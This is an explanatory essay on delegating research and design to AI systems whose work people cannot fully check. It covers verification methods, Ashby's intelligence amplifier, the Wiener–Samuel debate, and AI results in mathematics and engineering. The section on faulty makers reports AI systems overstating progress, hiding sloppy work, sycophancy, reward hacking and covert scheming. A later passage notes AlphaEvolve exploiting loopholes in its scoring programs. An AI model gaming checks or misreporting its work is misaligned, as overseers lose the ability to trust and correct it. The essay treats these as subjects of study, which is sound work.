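# Delegating design and research to more capable AI systems, and the limits of capability amplification

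## What does it mean to delegate work one could not do?

To delegate is to give a task to another agent, a person or a machine, and rely on the result. People delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly to save time and partly to get work they could not have done themselves, such as a mathematical proof or an engineering design beyond their competence. How far they can rely on such work depends on whether anyone can verify that it is correct, which varies widely from task to task.

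A woman who reads Spanish and English asks an AI system to translate a Spanish letter into English. She could have translated it herself in an hour. She checks the result by reading the two texts side by side and retranslating any sentence that looks doubtful.

Suppose a man asks an AI system to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is a given sixty-digit number. He could never find them by hand, because trying possible divisors one after another could take up to 10³⁰ divisions. But if the system returns two thirty-digit numbers, he can check the answer in an afternoon by multiplying them with pencil and paper, which takes 900 single-digit multiplications and the additions.

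Suppose an AI developer asks its most capable system to design a successor that is safe and even more capable. The developer's staff could not produce such a design themselves, and they cannot tell from reading it whether the successor will be safe. If they build and run the successor to find out, they risk the harm they wanted the design to prevent.

The letter is work the delegator could do, only more slowly. The factors are work the delegator could not do but can check, and the successor is work the delegator can neither do nor check. These descriptions depend on the person as well as the task. If the woman had read only English, she could have judged whether the translation was fluent but not whether it was faithful, and her position would have been closer to the AI developer's. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) similarly argues that in alignment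 research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, some tasks are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for everyone else. The factors also fit the common claim that checking is easier than doing, which people dispute for many other kinds of work. All three cases concern delegators as they stand. They leave open whether many limited workers could together manage what none of them could alone, which is the idea behind capability amplification.

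### What the delegator hands over

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the job, so somebody becomes accountable for the outcome. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can receive considerable authority. They act on vague instructions in ordinary language, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that users therefore hand over much of the say in how the task is done. With the letter, the agent might decide whether to keep the writer's stiff politeness. With the successor, it might decide which dangers matter and how much testing is enough, and so partly decide what "safe" means.

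Generation is producing a piece of work, and verification is determining whether that work is correct and fit for its purpose. Verification requires comparing the work with a specification, which is a statement of what the work must achieve.

Specifications often fail by leaving something out. The man with the sixty-digit number asked for two *smaller* numbers. If he had asked only for two whole numbers with the right product, the system could have returned 1 and the original number. That answer would pass the multiplication test but give him no new information. He would notice at once and ask again, because he understands what he wants from a factor.

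A delegator who wants a complicated machine may not have this protection. A comment on the post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gives the example of someone who asks for a fusion power generator but does not understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions about a design, let alone evaluate it. The design could meet every stated requirement and still have a dangerous property that nobody thought to list. Experts write poor specifications too. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a more experienced person may overestimate what the worker already knows and so under-specify the request.

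### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some specifications leave more room for argument than others. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Their example is proving a mathematical result. Crisp tasks can still be hard, since a proof may take years to find even though any proposed proof is either valid or invalid.

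A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about whether someone did it well. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on how to measure what AI systems can do, separates two sources of fuzziness. The goal itself may be unclear, or the goal may be clear but hard to check. Fuzziness alone is often harmless. For example, nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as a bus, and people might disagree about a converted minibus, but they can correctly judge whether most photographs show a bus.

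The difficult cases are the fuzzy tasks whose results people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise tasks. Their main example is an overall safety assessment of a new AI system, which estimates from a whole body of research how likely it is that the system has no hidden objective. Readers may find such an assessment convincing whether or not the estimate is sound.

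The word "systematically" is important in this definition because more effort of the same kind makes judgement more reliable only when the mistakes are not shared. Suppose eleven reviewers each judge a piece of work correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right about 92% of the time, and more reviewers would raise the figure further. If all eleven instead share a blind spot, they will make the same mistake, and adding a twelfth reviewer with the same blind spot will not correct it.

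### Five ways of checking

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can read it and try to follow its claims, or can ask about the professors' reputations and the peer review. Of the five ways to check delegated work, three are mainly output-focused: trying the result, testing it against a formal statement, and having an expert read it. The other two, inspecting how the maker produced the work and going by the maker's record, are process-focused.

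The most familiar way to check delegated work is to try the result, such as by running the program or driving the car round a track. This works only if people can observe the outcome soon enough for it to be useful and can tolerate a failure. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how one delegates it: a bad draft of an email does little harm, while a deleted database or an executed trade may be impossible to undo. Some failures also stay hidden for a long time. For example, a year of standing doesn't show whether a bridge will survive a once-in-a-century flood.

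When a full trial is too dangerous, people use a safer but less direct test. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them if it does not. Experiments in a petri dish are safe, but may not predict what happens in a body. The trade-off is extreme for the successor system, because the direct test is to deploy a powerful system that may be unsafe. Its developers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the successor, which is itself a fuzzy task.

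A formal test avoids judgement of this sort. It needs a specification exact enough to check mechanically, and work in a form to which the check applies. For the factors, the specification is two whole numbers, each greater than 1, whose product is the given number. For proofs and computer programs, the method is formal verification, in which a computer checks that a proof or program satisfies a statement written in a formal language. Tomašev and colleagues call delegation under such conditions "trustless", since the delegator need not trust the maker at all. Somebody must still be sure that the formal statement means what the delegator wanted. If the specification for the factors left out "each greater than 1", for example, the answer "1 and the original number" would satisfy it. There is no accepted formal statement of what makes a translation faithful or an AI system safe.

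When no formal statement exists and a trial would be too risky, an expert can read the work. The expert must be able to follow it, have time to do so, and be independent of the maker. The delegator also needs a way to tell who the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts is more credible. *Evaluating expertise*, an online essay, suggests consulting other experts about them, but the delegator must then know which of those people to believe. The difficulty is greater for work that goes beyond what any living specialist understands, because even the best available reader cannot follow the argument.

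Inspecting how the maker produced the work requires access to the process and some knowledge of which processes lead to good results. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring only the final outcome from monitoring intermediate steps, methods and the use of resources. With an AI system, an inspector may be able to see the actions it took, the reasoning it wrote out along the way and, given suitable tools, some of its internal states. The written reasoning can mislead an inspector, since it does not always match what went on inside the system. A maker can also use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the data, but this does not show that the computation was the right one to run.

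When all else fails, a delegator can rely on the maker's record, which people often consult first in ordinary life. The record must include enough past tasks that were similar to the new one and whose results someone could check. *Evaluating expertise* notes that a record may be incomplete or may not exist yet. It can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A record also depends on the checks behind it, since work that only looked right is recorded as a success if nobody found the fault.

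When a task is harder than any that people can check, a system's track record can only come from easier tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. They train a system on the first level, test it on the second, and treat the result as evidence about the third. In the notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he calls the general strategy of building outwards from what people can verify "epistemic bootstrapping". The delegator cannot observe whether the step from the second level to the third resembles the step from the first to the second.

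In practice people combine these methods. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent one that good. The same story from a far more capable speaker would be weaker evidence. How much one can learn from reading an output therefore depends on what one knows about its maker, and this becomes more of a problem as the maker becomes more capable.

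### Three kinds of faulty maker

Delegated work can be wrong because the maker was incapable or careless, or because it had other aims. An incapable maker tries to do the task and fails without knowing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "mistakes" for harmful cases in which an AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to consequences the developer did not intend.

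A careless maker cuts corners and makes the result sound better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that stop early and claim to have finished, play down problems, and make sloppy or incomplete work look good. The author distinguishes this from sabotage and from any coherent hidden goal, and suspects that training rewarded these habits on poorly graded tasks. Carlsmith lists two related failures that also require no hidden plan: sycophancy, where a system produces content that plays to the evaluator's biases, and reward hacking, where it cheats to score well, for example by getting round the tests its program was supposed to pass.

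A worker whose aims differ from those of the person delegating the task may deliberately produce faulty work, or hold back good work it could have done. Economists study the human version as the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does a task has different motives from the person who set it. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI system "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a system misaligned, in a narrow sense, if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For instance, the system might give confident answers that it knows are incorrect but that survive human scrutiny.

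Cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. A system that overstates its progress belongs in one category if it knows it is doing so and in the other if it does not, and Redwood Research reports that it is hard to tell whether a system believes its own excuses for stopping early. A failure of ability can also look the same from the outside as a failure of effort.

The right way to check delegated work depends on whether its flaws might be deliberately hidden. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose review process catches a programmer's innocent bugs but would miss bugs the programmer was trying to hide. The review is good enough if the employer has separate reasons to think the programmer isn't hiding any. Those reasons are missing when the work comes from an AI system with other aims, which can also build up a good record by behaving well on every task that people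 can check. Formal tests are the most reliable in this case because their results don't depend on who did the work. For example, multiplying two proposed thirty-digit factors gives the same product whoever supplied them.

Most of the difficulties of delegating work that one cannot check do not depend on hidden aims, however. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that research by AI systems could still produce convincing but badly wrong conclusions about safety. If people train a system on their own flawed judgements, it will tend to make, unintentionally, the errors that they fail to notice. A mistaken design for a successor could then read well and pass every review that the developer's staff know how to carry out, and the successor would still be unsafe.

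## How far does the comparison with machines that amplify strength hold?

People use machines to lift what they could not lift themselves, so it seems natural to expect that a machine could also solve problems beyond its user's intelligence. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out this comparison in detail. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he pointed out that a workman of his day had a thousand horsepower available, although his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. People reached that figure by learning to control sources of power in nature, which gave them far more than the Romans could ever have gained by breeding stronger slaves. Ashby proposed to do the same for intelligence.

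Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can do no more than its designer, because it selects only what the designer built it to select. He replied that a medieval engineer might have argued in the same way that no machine could amplify a man's power, since none gives out more work than the man puts in. A steam engine amplifies power without violating conservation of energy because it works in two stages. A stoker shovels coal into the furnace, and the burning coal then turns the factory's wheels. Neither stage creates energy, but the coal releases far more than the stoker spends lifting it.

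Ashby chose selection as the counterpart in thinking to physical power. He argued that solving a problem means selecting an appropriate answer from all the possible ones. Producing possibilities is easy. A child who doodles symbols at random could in principle write cos²x + sin²x = 1, but would be just as likely to write cos²x + sin²x = 2. As the child learns mathematics, the child stops writing the false versions. Ashby concluded that geniuses are remarkable for how well they discard bad ideas, and that people admire them for the wrong reason.

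Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose a man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and decides on Green. He has chosen between two options, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 15.6 times is about 50,000. The man's small selection has determined a much larger one. Ashby gave the appointment of a personnel manager as another example, since the directors select the person who will select everyone else. In this sense much ordinary delegation already amplifies selection. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano later used "amplification" for something else, a process built from many uses of a limited reasoner.)

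### Selecting one design out of a million

Suppose an engineer wants a pump and faces twenty design choices with two options each, such as a rubber or a metal seal. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible pumps, and only one is good enough. If each yes-or-no judgement rules out half of the remaining designs, she needs twenty judgements. If she has to try the designs one at a time, she may need more than a million trials, and about half that on average. At a minute each, the judgements take twenty minutes and the trials take up to two years without a break.

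Which of these she faces depends on whether the choices are independent. If a rubber seal works better in any pump design, she can choose it and move on. If the best seal depends on the motor, and the best motor on the housing, she may have to test whole pumps. Ashby gave a more extreme case, with a thousand components and a hundred possibilities for each. Testing every combination at one per second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and a machine a million million times faster would hardly improve on this. Selecting each component separately would take little more than a day. He thought most real problems fall between these extremes, because natural laws and past experience rule out many combinations, but he accepted that one can estimate the time only by studying the particular problem.

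But the twenty judgements require a lot of knowledge. To say which half of the designs contains the good one, the engineer must know something about 524,288 pumps that nobody has built. Someone who can do this twenty times can already design the pump. Someone who could not have designed it is more likely to be able to test whether a finished pump works, which is the slow way of searching.

A machine can help this person by doing the slow search quickly. If it can simulate and test a thousand pumps a second, it will get through all the designs in under eighteen minutes. Ashby recommended searching in a model because it is faster. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The result depends on how well the model matches the real thing, and the person still has to tell the machine what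 counts as a good pump.

### What the person must still supply

Ashby illustrated the division of labour with the homeostat, an electrical device with four needles. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the device changed its internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles settled there. Its designer had not foreseen which combinations would work and had supplied only the stopping condition, the random settings and the mechanism connecting them.

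Ashby hoped that larger machines of this kind would solve social problems. A government might ask for a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would search for an arrangement that met all three conditions. People would still choose the conditions. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, describes this choice and the construction of the machine as the two ways human intelligence enters the system. The designer does not need to know what alternatives the machine is choosing among.

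The conditions are a specification, as defined earlier, and can fail in the same way. A police state that imprisoned the unemployed might satisfy all three. Amplifying selection does not correct such an error, just as the secretary would have found Brown's number equally efficiently if Brown had been the wrong plumber. The machine also needs a way to detect whether the conditions hold. Ashby assumed a channel that carried this information, and so left out much of the difficulty of verification. The assumption is reasonable for four needles but harder to justify for violent crime, since a fall in reported crimes could mean that fewer people were reporting them. Nobody knows how to build the channel for a property such as the safety of a new AI system.

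Games avoid this difficulty because their rules determine who has won. Ashby had already used chess in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, to ask whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, he answered that it can if it learns from its own experience. The games it plays then give it information that the designer never had. Krippendorff similarly writes that a computer can play no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves in advance, but can play better if it examines more alternatives and remembers what succeeded.

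Programs for checkers (draughts) soon supported Ashby's answer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could clearly beat the person who programmed them. He added that they were still clumsy at finishing off an opponent, and that chess machines played only at a fair amateur level. The checkers result refutes the claim that a machine can never outdo its maker, but for a task where people had fully defined what counted as winning and could see the result on the board.

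### The comparison with a crane

A crane operator lifting a steel beam onto a roof can see whether the beam is up, knows where it should go, and can stop the lift by letting go of the lever. A person who asks an AI system for a design may be unable to tell whether the design works, know what a good one would look like, or stop the system partway.

It is easy to check a crane's work because lifting a beam and seeing where it is are different abilities. A clerk too weak to lift one end of the beam can still see that it is on the roof. In intellectual work, checking the result often requires the same abilities as producing it. Judging a reactor design, for example, takes largely the same knowledge as creating it. There are exceptions, such as the sixty-digit number from the previous section, whose factors anyone can check by multiplying them.

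The contrast is only partial, because crane users also rely on things they cannot see. The hook may have a crack inside it, for example. But an engineer can test the crane by hanging a weight heavier than its normal load while nobody is underneath. Many designs can be tested in a similar way. When a design can't be, the user of the machine that produced it lacks a check that crane users have.

The user of a crane can also specify the goal by pointing at it. People who want a design often know what they want only in outline, and discover the rest when they see a design that lacks it. Wiener compared them to characters in stories about magic that takes wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 without thinking to rule out harm to his family, and receives that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

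A crane operator can stop a lift by letting go of the lever, because the crane does nothing without its operator and a half-finished lift usually leaves the beam hanging safely. Ashby, by contrast, imagined coupling his proposed amplifier to the real economy, where it would force one change after another until the chosen conditions held, and act again if they lapsed. A government that came to regret its conditions would have to disconnect the machine, and would be left with the changes the machine had already made. But a machine that outperforms its maker is not necessarily hard to stop. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) noted that a designer who lost to his own chess machine could easily weaken its play.

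Another difference is that an intelligent system can influence its user's judgement. A crane has no effect on where its operator thinks the beam should go. Ashby's Romans wanted strong slaves, and a slave's strength had no effect on his master's opinions. Wiener thought that a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master must often have controlled what his master did. He argued that we want a servant to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot have both completely. A system that can design a reactor can usually also explain why the design is good, and a user who knows less than the system may have little else to judge it by.

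### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener agreed with Ashby that machines could exceed the limits of their designers, and thought this made them dangerous as well as useful. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but worried that they might understand it too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall even with good brakes. He argued that to prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with what the machines do.

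An off switch is not enough, because someone may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know that they should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a neurological condition in which people may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense what position they are in. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in this example happens very fast, but the bottles pile up faster than the owner finds out about the problem.

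Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to direct a push-button war. Fighting enough of these wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably to be interrupted, people should be sure before starting it that its purpose is the one they really want.

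Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had demonstrated his own checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), that it has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it produces only what someone has put into it. The intentions it appears to have, he argued, are either those the programmer specified or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

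Samuel's argument is a good reply to anyone who fears that a machine will spontaneously rebel, but it does not address the bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener also saw trouble in what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer who has written the rules may not know what follows from them. He thought that automatic programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

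Samuel's claim that nothing comes out except what went in also resembles the medieval engineer's argument about work. Ashby's answer applies here too, because a learning machine takes in information from its experience, and the programmer need not know what that information contains. This matters more for current AI systems than for Samuel's program. Their developers write the training procedure, but much of the systems' behaviour depends on more data than any person could read.

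Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject neither a myth nor a threat, and wrote about problems that people ought to delegate to machines. He still held this view in 1981, when he commented on another of Wiener's papers that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good (Samuel, 1981). He was right that computers had done good, but Wiener's warning was about machines whose actions people cannot judge or interrupt in time. Two decades of experience with machines that people could correct is weak evidence about machines of that kind.

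Samuel and Wiener were closer on who is to blame. Samuel objected to holding the computer responsible for human failings, and Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness about what people can and cannot leave to machines. In both views, the user is responsible for deciding what to delegate, but the two men disagreed about how well the user can foresee the consequences.

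### Augmentation as an alternative

At about the same time, two American computing pioneers proposed what is now called augmentation, a way of using computers that kept the person involved in the reasoning. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, observed that in earlier combinations of people and machines, the operator supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion, and the machine only extended the arm or the eye. A crane fits this description. In automated systems, by contrast, the remaining human operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

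Licklider wanted something between these. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer calculated, plotted graphs and tested models against data. He particularly wanted computers to help with problems that people cannot state properly at first. A person might begin with a rough idea, see from the computer's results that it was flawed, and revise it. Unlike Ashby's user, who has to name the right conditions before the search begins, Licklider's user can work them out along the way.

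Licklider kept a record of his working hours in 1957 to see how much a computer could contribute. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, mainly by finding information, calculating and plotting. In one case he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that a sample of one, himself, was inadequate.

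His figure also implies that he could work at most 6.7 times as fast, because even if a computer did all of the preparatory work instantly, the other 15% would take as long as before. By contrast, a thousand horsepower is ten thousand times what a workman's muscles supply. Augmentation could still improve the quality of his thinking, or make it worth attempting problems he had avoided because the calculations were too tedious. But as long as a person has to do part of the reasoning, the speed of the whole depends on that person.

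Douglas Engelbart put even more weight on understanding. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) examined the whole system formed by a person and their tools, concepts and methods. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension they need and derive solutions. A machine that returned a correct answer its user could not follow would fully meet Ashby's standard but only part of Engelbart's.

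With augmentation, the user can therefore still judge the result, revise the goal and stop, which is what makes a crane safe to use. But augmentation excludes any work the user cannot follow even with help, including some of the work people most want from AI. Licklider did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and that the partnership before then might last ten years or five hundred.

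### Where the comparison holds

Ashby was right that a little selection by a person can control a great deal of selection by a machine. This happened with the checkers programs, and it happens now when people set a test and an AI program searches for a design that passes it. If the test is reliable, the user does not need to understand how the program searches, just as a crane operator does not need to understand how diesel burns.

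Whether the user stays in control depends on the task. The man with the sixty-digit number, like the crane operator, can judge the result, knows the goal and can stop. Someone who needs a translation from a language they cannot read cannot judge the result, and the AI developer who asks for a safe successor may be unable to do any of the three. A more powerful search makes that developer's problem worse unless the developer also gets better at judging the results, because a more thorough search is more likely to find a design that passes the available tests without being safe.

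## Have AI systems designed or solved what unaided people could not?

AI systems have produced results that people had not managed on their own, but this claim covers four different achievements. A system may do a specialist's work much faster, search through more possibilities than any team could try, arrive at a structure that no engineer would have proposed, or solve a problem that experts tried and failed to solve. Speed alone is the weakest of these, because a specialist with enough time could produce the same result. Solving a problem that experts failed to solve is the strongest, but this requires evidence that they really tried.

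### Structures no engineer would have proposed

Long before current AI, machines were finding designs that their users did not understand. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described one in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a chip that software can rewire, and limited the circuit to a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner. He also left out the clock signal that engineers normally use to synchronize the parts of a digital circuit.

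A program began with fifty random arrangements of the cells. It loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how well the output separated the two tones. It then combined the best arrangements and made random changes to produce new ones. After about 5,000 rounds the circuit worked, but Thompson could not explain how. Fewer than forty of the hundred cells affected the result. A few of those had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. They presumably acted through physical side effects that engineers usually try to suppress.

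The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the same arrangement into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7% and took another hundred rounds of evolution to recover. His test had rewarded success in one place on one chip, over a temperature range of about ten degrees. An engineer would have assumed that a circuit should work on every chip of the same model, but the specification did not require it.

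Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has designed parts of wireless chips in a similar way. These parts are patterns of metal that guide and filter radio waves, and engineers usually build them from a small set of familiar shapes. The group divided the area into tiny squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of 25 by 25 squares allows about 10¹⁸⁸ patterns. The group trained a neural network to predict almost instantly how a pattern would affect radio waves, which normally takes a slow simulation, and then used a program to search for patterns with the required behaviour. The results look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. But the group manufactured chips from the designs and measured their performance, so trusting them does not require understanding them. Some of the proposed patterns do not work, and human designers still have to catch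 these.

The evidence is less direct for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny changes in distance by sending laser light along arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) let a program adjust a large generic layout of lasers and mirrors to maximize its simulated sensitivity. They published fifty layouts that beat the best existing plans for a next-generation detector in simulation, some of which could survey up to fifty times the volume of space. Nobody has built any of these layouts, but the physicists have worked out how some of them work, so people can learn from these unfamiliar designs.

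### Searching more widely

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same cycle of variation and selection to computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any version of it. A language model proposes changes to the code. The system runs each new version, keeps the ones that score well and gives them back to the model to build on. The model's changes are at least plausible, whereas random mutations, as in Thompson's experiment, would almost always break a program.

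AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had found a better method that could be repeated to handle larger matrices. Google DeepMind reported that, on more than fifty open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Mathematicians had looked for some of these improvements themselves, but the system could generate and test far more programs. When Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles and three co-authors later tried it on 67 problems, they found that it was also good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring programs.

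Developers have since built many systems on this principle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several that work on AI itself. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which builds an archive of coding agents that modify their own code and uses benchmark scores to decide which agents to keep. In another, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and, according to their developer, beat the human baseline.

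Protein designers face a similar search but must test their candidates in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and with twenty options at each position, a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. RFdiffusion, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, starts from a random cloud of positions and refines it step by step into a shape that should fit a chosen target. Other programs then choose amino acids that should fold into that shape and discard unpromising candidates. In 2023 the group reported that it had made fewer than a hundred designs for each of five targets and that 19% of them attached to their targets as intended. In 2025 Baker and his collaborators reported that their designed proteins neutralised snake toxins and that 80% to 100% of treated mice survived, depending on the toxin and dose.

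Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two language models trained on DNA, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. According to CAS, a chemical information service, a mixture of these overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus used as a template, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. CAS says the main remaining difficulty is building and screening the designs, because the number that researchers must test rises much faster with genome length than the computation needed to generate them. Researchers can tolerate a low success rate if each test is safe and gives a clear answer, but they still have to run every test.

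### Problems that experts had tried to solve

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI systems can succeed where experts failed, because its open problems are on record. Paul Erdős alone posed more than a thousand problems, many of which are still open. But a problem can stay open for decades because nobody worked on it. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem in January 2026 with little human help, Terence Tao warned that many of the easier ones had never been seriously studied, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Some earlier "solutions" had turned out to be in published papers already. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a database of attempts at the time showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most successes on easier problems.

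In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture had been open since 1946, and many papers had been written about it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the central technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers also described two occasions when a model solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

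Such successes do not show how often AI systems fail. Developers had usually announced solutions without disclosing how many problems they had tried, what they had spent or how much mathematicians had helped. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore set up a more controlled test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still unsolved. A problem qualified only if a solution found by a person would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

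Each system had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It worked without human guidance or internet access, but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

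Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the spending limit was not applied exactly, because Epoch first calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which were about half Astra's real ones. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count a third solution, which had cost $405, but reported it among further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

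| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs that are close to two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

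One of these solutions is to Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. For four numbers, {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and mathematicians had found sets that lower it to about 0.22. Astra proved that suitable sets can bring it as close to zero as one likes, so the conjecture is false. Its proof does not give the size of the sets needed, but Bloom thinks a little more work could probably provide it.

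Astra solved both problems every time it tried, which suggests that the two official successes were not luck. More attempts did little for most of the other problems. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of them without solving any. All the attempts cost over $220,000. The test may understate mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument and still fail to express it in Lean. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean.

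Within weeks, by 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This count includes solutions from any source at any cost, so it is not comparable with Astra's two out of 68. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On this evidence, AI systems have solved problems that experts tried and failed to solve, at least in mathematics.

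### Faster work and a disputed discovery

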